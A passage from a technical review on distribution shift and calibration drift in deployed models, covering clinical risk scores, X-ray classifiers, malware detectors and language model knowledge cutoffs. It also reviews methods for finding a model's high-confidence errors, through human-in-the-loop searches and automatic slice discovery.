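| D: poor outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.00 / −0.08 / −0.19 |

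In systems A and B, calibration got clearly worse while the AUC hardly changed, so anyone who checked only the AUC would have noticed the problem months late. System D's AUC, however, fell by 0.03 in the first six months.

A slope of 0.71 means that if system A put one patient's odds at ten times another's, the true ratio was about five. Label shift can't explain that slope, or much of the change in the intercepts. The share of system A's patients who went to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. If that range also covers the validation data, a change in prevalence accounts for at most 0.05 of the 0.38 drop in the intercept. By the same calculation, it accounts for less than a third of the drop for the other three systems.

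Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened most when inputs were missing or late. In systems A and B, these were often recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not completed. The patients themselves may not have changed, but their records had. p(x|y) therefore changed, because x is the data the model receives, not the patient's actual condition.

A rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in system A's calibration slope. The corresponding figure for changes in patient demographics was only 0.05. These are correlations from at most 24 monthly figures per system, and other changes in the hospital over that time, such as a new treatment policy, could have affected both the paperwork and the outcomes.

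Several smaller studies also found good ranking but poor calibration. A thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* had an AUC of nearly 0.90 at an outside hospital, but its calibration slope was 0.30, and only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted.

Such a result doesn't always mean that the data have shifted. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, researchers applied a model to 152 later patients and found a slope of 0.58 and an intercept of −1.23. But neither the six predictors nor the rate of severe thirst had changed significantly. If the patients were the same, a model that had been right on average during development should still have been. Either the model was miscalibrated from the start, or the predictors had changed in combination, which testing them one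 by one didn't reveal.

A small training set can also make it hard to tell whether distribution shift caused a model's errors. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports that a model's expected calibration error rose from 0.058 in cross-validation to 0.353 on patients from 2024. Antibiotic policies and bacterial strains may well have changed, but the model was trained on only 210 cases.

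Drift can also be harmless. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at different hospitals. Their AUCs were stable over the years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but not enough to affect the models' clinical usefulness.

### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

A model's performance can drop more when it is used at a different hospital than after a few years at the same one. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

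The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals it came from. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image rated more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

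Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner, but most other parts of the image also indicated the source. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department images from ward images every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department stored its images with the colours inverted.

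About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, as did 20% of the others. If an image looked like it came from Mount Sinai, that therefore multiplied its odds of pneumonia by about 4.5. This likelihood ratio held in the training data but did not apply in Indiana, where none of the images came from Mount Sinai. The distribution of images within each class had changed, much as it did in the white dogs example.

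To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Pneumonia appeared in 5% of the images in each set, but the sets differed in how those images were split between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new images from both sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
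| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's source predicted pneumonia, the better the network performed at the hospitals it was trained on and, generally, the worse it performed in Indiana. This is unusually direct evidence of a cause, because the experiment was meant to vary only the pneumonia rates at the two sources. The Indiana figures are rough, though, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

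Labels also differed between the hospitals. At Mount Sinai, an image counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two. Some of the gap between the pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% may come from this difference in labeling. Zech and colleagues also plotted calibration and found slopes from 0.047 to 10.4, where 1 is ideal. Because the rates and labels differed so much, these slopes can't show how much of the miscalibration came from changes in the images.

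A model's performance can also vary within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model at one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022. A change in prevalence alone can't explain the drop, but the two figures don't show whether the cause was the disease, the patients or the imaging. They also don't measure the model's confidence.

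### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of medical record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is best treated early. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported, and its calibration was poor. At a common alert threshold, it flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

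The hospital's patients probably differed from those Epic had used, but the definition of sepsis also differed, because Epic relied on billing codes while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise. When the definition of y changes, p(y|x) changes even if every patient stays the same. The Michigan figures can't separate the effects of the two differences. They also don't show drift, because nobody had measured the model's performance there earlier in the same way.

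In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that date to 21% three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

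Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But cancellations alone can't account for the change. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The other 410 daily alerts must have come from new patients or from higher scores.

The inputs had clearly shifted, but it is impossible to tell how from the number of alerts alone. More patients may have had sepsis, which would be label shift. COVID-19 may also have caused the fever and rapid breathing typical of sepsis in patients without bacterial sepsis, which would change p(x|y). Wong and colleagues did not check which alerts were correct, so it is unknown whether the model made more errors.

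#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on its own records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it was trained using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. They set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

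| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the same score meant different things at different sites. A score of 20 would be above the threshold in Michigan and well below it at the other three.

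Prevalence doesn't explain the differences. Sepsis was more common in Michigan than at Emory, which should have made Michigan's alerts more precise, but they were only half as precise. If Michigan had had Emory's false positive rate, its precision would have been about 30%.

One likely reason is the mix of cases within the sepsis class. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. Sepsis that starts later, in patients already being treated for something else, is harder to predict. But each site had also tuned the model to its own data, so the table compares four somewhat different models as well as four groups of patients. The main results cover ranking and alerts, and calibration is shown only in plots.

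### Predictions that change the outcome

Once staff act on a model's predictions, its later accuracy becomes hard to interpret. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 30% chance of getting worse without early treatment. If its alerts lead staff to step in early and prevent 100 of the 300 expected cases, only 200 patients get worse. The model then looks overconfident by ten percentage points, although its predictions were correct.

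Retraining on those records could harm patients. The new model would learn a risk of 20%, and if that is below the alert threshold, staff would stop intervening and 300 patients would get worse again. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes the general point about the T-MACS model, noting that its use in practice can change how predictors relate to outcomes and so degrade the model.

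Some of the overprediction in Kopanitsa's systems A and B might come from successful treatment, because staff saw the systems' scores and could act on them. The data can't rule this out. Calibration had little relation to how often staff dismissed or overrode alerts, but that rate is only a rough measure of how much the alerts changed treatment.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Patients with sepsis whom nobody treated are never recorded as cases. In the study's favour, the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version of the model was introduced, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old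 one.

The cleanest solution would be to run a model silently for a while, or to withhold its alerts for a random group of patients. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Hospitals also have to wait for outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, the delay was one to three days for system A and two to eight weeks for system C. A model can therefore make many bad predictions before anyone can check them against outcomes. Missing and late inputs are visible immediately, so they are useful warnings, but they don't show whether the predictions are wrong.

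### Malware and abandoned calls

Outside medicine, people can deliberately use a model's outputs to change its later inputs. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that people who write malicious software often submit early versions to public scanning services and rewrite the code until no scanner detects it. The scanners' outputs thus contribute to a change in p(x|malware), which correcting for a new proportion of malware would not fix.

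Some drift in malware detection comes from sources other than attackers. *McNdroid* (2026) covers 12 years of Android apps and tracks changes in malware, in harmless apps and in the mix of malware families. In *LAMDA* (2025), another Android collection, detectors had higher F1 scores on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on apps from 2018, so the damage doesn't grow steadily with time. However, F1 doesn't measure confidence or calibration, and it depends partly on how much of each year's sample is malware.

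*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models trained to predict which callers would hang up before anyone answered. Models that learned from the earliest period, using basic features, had AUCs of 0.32 to 0.38 in the last period, which is worse than random. At 0.32, a caller who hung up had a 68% chance of getting a lower risk score than one who stayed.

Fewer callers were hanging up by then, but label shift can't reverse a ranking. The researchers concluded that staffing changes had altered the relation between the features and the outcome. Their results support this, because adding operational measures to the inputs raised one early model's AUC to 0.715. Recording the cause of a shift can turn part of a change in p(y|x) into a change in the mix of inputs, as in the lending example. Training on a later period worked better than adding these measures, and the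 best model trained this way had an AUC of 0.77 and an expected calibration error of 0.006.

### Language models and events after their training data end

A language model's training data end at some date, but people keep asking it about later events. The correct answer to a question such as "What was US inflation in June 2023?" never changes, but a model trained only on earlier text could not have learned it, so this is a covariate shift into a region where p(x) was zero. If someone asks whether a person is alive, the correct answer can change, and p(y|x) changes with it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) gives the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died in March 2025. A model with older data may answer that he is alive.

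Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about US economic data, share prices and interest rates from 1999 to 2026. They asked for each value in a multiple-choice question, and separately had the model choose between stating that it knew the value and stating that it was guessing. To measure knowledge, they left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so guessing would score about 27%.

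Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021, though its developer gives December 2023 as the end of its training data. The model still claimed to know facts dated up to early 2023 at more than half the rate for earlier facts, so for well over a year's worth of facts, it often claimed knowledge when its accuracy was no better than chance.

GPT-5, released in 2025, had the opposite fault. It answered 76% of the test facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Of the facts it said it did not know, it got 75% right within the period it had learned about and 33% right after that period. The models said only whether they knew or were guessing, which is a cruder measure than a probability, so the study can't show how well calibrated either model was.

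Some models decline to answer instead. In *LLMLagBench*, refusal rates for events after a model's knowledge cutoff ranged from 13% for a small Gemma model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gap probably reflects how developers trained the models to respond when unsure, since none of them had data on those events. *TiEBe* (2025) found that accuracy on world events dropped for 2023 to 2025 and that most models refused more questions about those years.

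Researchers who compare a model's performance before and after its knowledge cutoff also need to know when its knowledge actually ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, for example because developers add user feedback later. Llama's knowledge ended more than two years before its stated cutoff. An error in either direction puts some events in the wrong group and can hide a real difference in performance.

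Even when the cutoff date is right, errors after it may not be due to the shift. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether scientific advances would happen by a given date, using 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026. The models were substantially overconfident. GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time on events after its cutoff, no better than a coin toss, but its accuracy on events before the cutoff was only 1.2 percentage points higher. Someone who tested it only on the later events could easily have blamed its errors on missing training data.

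## Studies that search for confident errors with human help

Hospitals usually find out whether a patient had sepsis, but the operators of many other systems never learn the correct answer. If a filter classifies a page of hate speech as harmless, for example, its operator may never know. Researchers have therefore asked people to look for confident errors. The idea that these errors cluster in particular regions of feature space comes largely from such searches.

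### Paying people to fool a classifier

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) tested two classifiers meant to keep advertisements away from hate speech and adult content. Checking random pages to find their errors would take far too long. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time on each class. A checker would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one page of hate speech that the classifier missed, and would also come across about 1,000 false alarms.

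The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would mislabel. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers began showing the classifier's output immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were easier to find than missed hate speech. The final version had separate tasks for missed offensive pages and wrongly flagged harmless ones. The pay for an error rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents.

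For comparison, students checked a stratified sample, with equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's score. This is a common way to find more errors than random sampling does. For hate speech, the classifier got 27% of the workers' pages wrong, against 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, the error rates were over 25% for the workers' pages and 16% for the sampled pages. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier rated harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the sample were near the decision boundary.

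These yields measure how well the search works, not how common confident errors are. Workers saw the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, so the 27% is a share of the pages they chose to submit, not of all the pages they looked at. The submitted pages also don't follow the target distribution.

Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the errors were isolated by training a new model on those the workers had found, to tell missed offensive pages from wrongly flagged harmless ones. The model did well on errors held back from training, so the errors had patterns that a model could learn. A model trained on pages from the stratified sample did less well on held-back pages from that sample, and neither model worked well on the other's pages. The researchers concluded that workers had found whole areas that the classifier got wrong and that sampling had missed.

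The workers' habits could produce the same result. If ten workers each find one kind of page that fools the classifier, and each sends in 20 more like it, pages of the same kind will appear in both the training data and the held-back data. The new model will then do well on the held-back data even if the classifier's other confident errors are scattered across thousands of kinds of page. Paying for each error encourages this repetition. Holding out all the pages from one worker or one website at a time would be a stricter test. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) reports that Attenberg and colleagues, in their extended 2015 study, valued confident errors from diverse web addresses, which should reduce the problem.

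### Grouping inputs and querying the groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues used an algorithm to search for confident errors by picking cases from a fixed unlabelled set, while a person only supplies their true labels. The algorithm needs no access to the training data or the model's inner workings. The user names a critical class, one where false positives are harmful, and the algorithm considers only cases that the model assigned to that class with confidence above 0.65.

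Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that confident errors caused by biased training data cluster in certain parts of feature space, and they cite Attenberg and colleagues in support. They also assume that the available features can distinguish those parts. Without such features, the errors already found could not help locate the others, and no algorithm could do better than a blind search.

The method begins with descriptive space partitioning, which sorts the cases into groups with short descriptions. A description is a combination of conditions on the features, such as "contains *moving* but not *dull*" for a film review. Each candidate description gets a penalty, which is higher for longer descriptions and for groups whose features and confidence scores vary more. The penalty is lower for groups that differ more from the others in those features and scores. The algorithm repeatedly picks the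 description that covers the most ungrouped cases relative to its penalty, until every case belongs to a group.

A bandit algorithm then decides which group to query. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines whose payouts are unknown. After one query in each group, the algorithm always goes to the group with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

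where n is the number of queries made in that group and T is the total number of queries. An error earns a reward of 1, minus a charge for the effort of labelling. Ignoring that charge, a group with four errors in ten queries scores 0.4 + 0.70 = 1.10 when T is 12. A group with no errors in two queries scores 0 + 1.58, so the algorithm tries it again before giving up on it.

Each query removes a case from its group, which changes the share of errors among the cases left. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give older results less weight. If a group had 40 cases left at the time of an earlier result and has 20 now, that result counts half as much as a new one.

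They tested the method on four datasets.

| Data | Task | What the training data lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Positive or negative | Randomly chosen subgroups of negative sentences |
| 10,000 sentences about films | Subjective or objective | Subgroups removed in the same way |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive or negative | All book reviews (training used electronics, testing used books) |
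| 25,000 photographs | Cat or dog | Black cats, and dogs of any colour but black |

The photographs recreate the white-dog example. The algorithm's groups included white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. It queried the two groups of dogs often, until it ran out of chihuahuas, and rarely queried the white cats because the model usually classified them correctly. When it could query a fifth of the cases, it collected more reward than querying at random or querying the least confident predictions. It also beat two methods that looked for the cases least like the training data, even though those methods had access to that data.

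Their most direct measurement of clustering uses entropy. If s_k is the share of all the errors that falls in group k, then

$$H = -\sum_k s_k \log_2 s_k$$

which is zero when one group holds every error and largest when the errors are spread evenly. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared this value with the entropy after they had reassigned cases to groups at random, keeping the group sizes the same. The real groups had 32% to 37% lower entropy on every dataset. To give a sense of scale, errors spread evenly over 16 groups have an entropy of 4 bits. A 35% reduction leaves 2.6 bits, the same as an even spread over about six groups.

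However, the groups also differ in confidence, and even a perfectly calibrated model makes more errors when it is less confident. Suppose such a model makes 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.66 and 1,000 with confidence 0.99. It will make about 340 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. The entropy of the errors across the two groups is then 0.19 bits, which is 81% lower than the roughly 1 bit that random regrouping would give. This reduction can occur even if there is nothing unusual about where the errors lie in feature space.

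Features did contribute something. When Lakkaraju and colleagues used a standard clustering method instead, entropy was much higher with confidence scores alone than with both confidence scores and features. Shuffling cases only among groups with similar confidence would show how much the features contributed.

### Rewarding coverage instead of count

The bandit algorithm gets the same reward for the tenth error in a group as for the first error in a new one. Bansal and Weld argue in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (2018) that this reward gives an incomplete picture of what a model gets wrong. When they ran an ideal version of the bandit search on the cat and dog photographs, most of the first five errors it found were tabby cats near what looked like a cage.

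They propose scoring a set of discovered errors S by how well it covers all the cases under consideration:

$$U = \sum_x c_x \max_{s \in S} e^{-d(x,s)/\sigma}$$

Here c_x is the model's confidence on case x, d is the distance in feature space, and σ sets how far one error's coverage reaches. Suppose two blind spots each contain 100 cases with confidence 0.9, and an error covers the cases around it with an average similarity of 0.5. The first error found adds 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45. If a second error in the same blind spot raises the average similarity to 0.6, it adds only 9, while an error in the other blind spot adds 45.

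Finding the best set of cases to query is computationally intractable, so Bansal and Weld's algorithm picks the case with the highest expected gain at each step. Expected gain is the chance that the case is an error multiplied by the coverage it would add if it were one. The algorithm bases its initial estimate of that chance on the model's confidence and updates it for a whole cluster whenever a query reveals a new label.

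| Dataset | Gain in coverage score over the bandit | Share of the score reached by a search that knows every error |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective | 24% | 63% |
| Film review sentiment | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The gains over the bandit are partly due to the choice of score, because the bandit was designed to maximise a different one. Bansal and Weld also report that their algorithm beat a simpler rule, querying the least confident predictions, on all four datasets. But when Maurer and Bennette repeated the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each dataset, with 100 queries per run, the simpler rule achieved better coverage every time.

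They trace this to the formula, in which the weight c_x belongs to the cases near an error and not to the error itself. An error made at 0.66 confidence can score highly if confident predictions surround it. Errors at 0.66 are easy to find, so collecting many of them is a good way to raise the score, but doing so reveals little about confident errors.

### Contradicting a rule

In *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), people again write inputs meant to cause errors, but with guidance. An algorithm first finds short rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, such as "a review that contains *best* and doesn't contain *bad* is positive". A worker then sees a review that fits the rule. If the review is negative, the worker reports an error. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite it to be negative but still fit the rule, for instance as "The best part was the closing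 credits."

A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next. The method earned 67.5% more reward than Lakkaraju and colleagues' search on film reviews, 32.1% more on food reviews and 68.5% more on text messages classified as spam or not spam. It had an advantage because workers could create new errors, while the earlier search could only pick from existing cases. Nobody knows how often texts like those the workers invented would appear in real use.

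Choosing the rules at random earned about as much as choosing them with the bandit algorithm. If most of the confident errors had clustered in a few rules, steering workers towards those rules should have earned more. So either the errors were spread fairly evenly over the rules, or workers could contradict almost any rule they were given.

### Counting only the errors beyond those expected

Maurer and Bennette's main objection applies to every search that counts errors above a fixed confidence threshold. If a search finds errors at the rate the model's confidence implies, such as 35% at a confidence of 0.65, it has only confirmed that the confidence was accurate.

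With a threshold of 0.65, such ordinary errors can easily make up most of the confident errors. If a calibrated model's scores are spread evenly between 0.65 and 1, it will be wrong 17.5% of the time. Two thirds of its errors will have confidence below 0.8, and only 2% above 0.95.

Maurer and Bennette therefore compare the errors found with the number that the model's confidence implies:

$$SDR = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{q}(1-c_q)}$$

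SDR stands for standardised discovery ratio, and the sum is over all queried cases. Fifty queries at an average confidence of 0.8 should turn up 10 errors, so finding 20 gives a ratio of 2.

They also designed a search with this aim. It rewards each error by log(1/(1−c)), where c is the model's confidence, so an error at 0.7 earns 1.2 and one at 0.99 earns 4.6. It then subtracts the average distance from each case to the nearest error found. On the two sets of film sentences, the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, and four searches had similar ratios. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, the models were most overconfident at higher confidence, and the new search usually did best. Its median ratio on the photographs was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit search. On the photographs, the bandit search did no better than querying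 the least confident predictions.

The objection weakens the evidence from searches that use the 0.65 threshold, but it barely affects the *Beat the Machine* errors at 100% confidence, where the expected number is zero. Expected errors can also be harmful. A user can plan for one random error in 20, but not for the model in the earlier example, which was calibrated at 95% confidence but always wrong about one kind of animal. If someone tested that model on 20 pictures of the animal, they would find 20 errors where its confidence implied one, a ratio of 20, even though the model is calibrated on average. A high ratio from a directed search is therefore evidence that the model is overconfident on the kind of input searched, but not that it is overconfident across the whole distribution.

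Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, applied the ratio to three image models after calibrating them with temperature scaling. They ran each search 1,000 times, with 50 queries per run. The first model was trained to tell cats from dogs on images that included no black cats. For this model, the bandit search, the coverage search and random queries all found errors at almost exactly the expected rate. The same was true of a shoe model that its developers had deliberately trained for too long.

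The third model learned to classify faces as male or female from colour photographs and was then tested on greyscale ones. Its accuracy was 98% on colour validation images and 81% on the greyscale test images. The existing searches found nearly twice as many errors as expected, but so did random queries. This suggests that the model was overconfident across the whole dataset rather than in a few blind spots that a search could exploit.

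Bennette and colleagues' own search did find more errors than expected. It measures how much an image's pixels must change before the model's answer does, and queries the images that need unusually little change given the model's confidence. On the cat and dog images, it found four times as many errors as expected after 20 queries and more than twice as many after 50. The first errors it found were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which the model had classified as cats.

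These errors share an obvious pattern, yet all the searches made queries that were about equally spread out. Bennette and colleagues measured the spread in a space derived from raw pixels, where two white dogs in different poses can be far apart. Whether errors form a cluster therefore depends on which features define the space, and a search that groups images by their pixels can miss a pattern that is obvious to a person.

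### Planted clusters and natural ones

Most of these experiments can't show that confident errors cluster on their own, because the researchers created the clusters. Bansal and Weld biased the film sentences by training a decision tree and deleting all the examples in one of its leaves, which are similar by construction. Vandenhof and Law sorted their training data into clusters and removed one. They also balanced the classes, which can add label shift. Such experiments can show that a search finds a known gap in the training data, but not how often similar gaps occur.

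The Amazon reviews are the best evidence among the four shared datasets, since the researchers changed only the type of product and deleted no subgroup of book reviews. Errors on these reviews were also more concentrated than under random regrouping, although the differences in confidence could explain some of that. The cluster of tabby cats is weaker evidence. Bansal and Weld had removed only black cats from the training data, so they apparently did not create this cluster deliberately, but it consists of a handful of similar photographs.

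The gaps are larger still in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021). Han, Dong and Demartini trained a model on three classes of image and tested it on six, so it had no correct label for about half of the test images. One such model labelled an aeroplane as a bird with 99.9% confidence.

They also point out that an algorithm that keeps returning to the groups with the most errors, as the earlier searches do, never examines errors scattered outside those groups. The errors it finds will therefore look clustered even if errors in general are not. Their method considers every confident prediction. For each image, it ranks the other images by similarity, once using the model's features and once using people's descriptions. It then selects the images for which the two rankings disagree most, has people label them and retrains the model.

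Labelling a random sample of confident predictions would avoid the bias, but it would take many labels. If 5% of the confident predictions are wrong, finding about 100 errors takes 2,000 labels.

### Evidence since 2022

In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether the neighbours of a confident error are errors too. They trained models to recognise nine kinds of indoor scene. One set of workers marked the objects a person needs to see to identify a scene, and another named the objects in the parts of the image that had most influenced the model. Comparing the two lists of objects gives an explanation such as "the model called this kitchen a bathroom because it did not use the oven". The method then marks other confident predictions in the same group of images as probable errors.

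On one dataset and model, 86% of the images that the method marked as false positives for a class were confident errors, compared with 63% for the bandit search. For images that the model had failed to recognise as their true class, the figures were 71% and 55%. Across all the tests, the method's F1 score was 31% higher than the bandit's. So images near a known error were very likely to be errors too, at least when the groups reflected what the images contained.

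Sharifi Noorian and colleagues planted nine patterns by removing objects from the training images. Removing beds from every class except bedrooms led to 618 confident errors on one dataset, while doing the same with chairs and conference rooms led to only nine. A gap in the training data creates a large cluster of errors only if the model comes to rely on the missing feature. The method also found errors that the researchers had not planted, such as hospital rooms labelled as bathrooms because they contained a sink and a counter, though the models that made these errors were still trained on altered data.

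*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) moves from finding blind spots to repairing them with artificial training examples. On a question-answering task, the method reduced the number of a language model's high-confidence errors, especially at the highest confidence levels. This reduction is consistent with each blind spot containing many similar errors but doesn't prove it, because training that made the model more cautious everywhere would have much the same effect.

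*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) tests its "cluster hypothesis" without planting any errors. It uses short programs, called filters, that block faulty output as a language model writes it. When a seven-billion-parameter model wrote MLIR, a language used inside compilers, three of the 20 filters caught 51.7% of the errors. One filter for three operations that don't exist in MLIR matched 35% of them.

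The three filters caught about 70% of the errors that all 20 could catch, and roughly a quarter of the errors escaped every filter. This is good evidence that one model's mistakes on one task can be concentrated in a few patterns. However, the figures don't separate confident errors from uncertain ones. A model that invents the name of an operation may also repeat the same mistakes more than one that misjudges a photograph or a review.

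## Studies that group errors automatically in feature space

Most of the effort in searches with human help goes into getting labels. Slice discovery starts from a labeled dataset, so the errors are easy to list and the task is to find what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give the example of a slice consisting of stop signs in snow, which a car's vision system misses. A company that knew about this slice could collect more pictures of snow or delay the launch in snowy regions.

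Slice discovery algorithms search for groups of similar cases that the model often gets wrong. Most of the studies count every error, however confident the model was, so they provide only indirect evidence about confident errors.

### How Domino works

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method that starts by embedding each image, which means giving it a position in a feature space. For ordinary photographs, the method uses CLIP's feature space, which contains phrases as well as images.

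Next, Domino sorts the cases into groups. It assumes that each case belongs to one of several hidden groups j, and that each group has a typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. For a case with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, the model's fit is

$$\sum_{j} P(j)\,P(z|j)\,\big[P(y|j)\,P(\hat{y}|j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

Domino finds the groups that best fit all the cases by expectation maximization, the technique that Saerens and colleagues used to estimate class proportions. The user sets γ, which controls how much the true and predicted labels count. Domino groups cases by appearance alone when γ is zero and by these labels alone when γ is very high.

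Finally, Domino describes each group by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for the group's most common class, and picking the phrase that best matches the result. For example, if a bird detector reports birds in pictures of empty sky, subtracting the average embedding of pictures without birds should leave something close to "sky".

### Tests with planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method, Domino, on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted the slices themselves, so they knew which ones Domino should find. Some slices were rare subclasses, some came from a misleading correlation, such as birds with sky, and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of cases.

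A much cruder method, which only sorted cases by true and predicted label, beat Domino's grouping step on correlation slices in photographs. If a model relies on sky to recognise birds, most of its false positives will probably show sky, so a list of false positives is enough to find the slice.

Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so a slice can exist without any distribution shift. A shift adds errors if it makes the slice a larger share of its class in deployment than in training.

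In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) group errors by their source in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, estimates how much the loss on each test case would change if a given training example were missing. It then groups test cases that depend on the same training examples, so the errors in a group should have the same cause.

If only the network's last layer counts, two cases tend to end up together when this product is large:

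$$\big[(y-c)\cdot(y'-c')\big]\times(r\cdot r')$$

Here y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, c is the model's list of probabilities, and r is the list of learned features. For two cases of the same class in a two-class problem, the first bracket is 1.8 if the model gets both wrong with 95% confidence, but only 0.095 if it gets one right and one wrong with that confidence. InfEmbed therefore tends to group confident errors and separate them from correct predictions, even when the features are alike.

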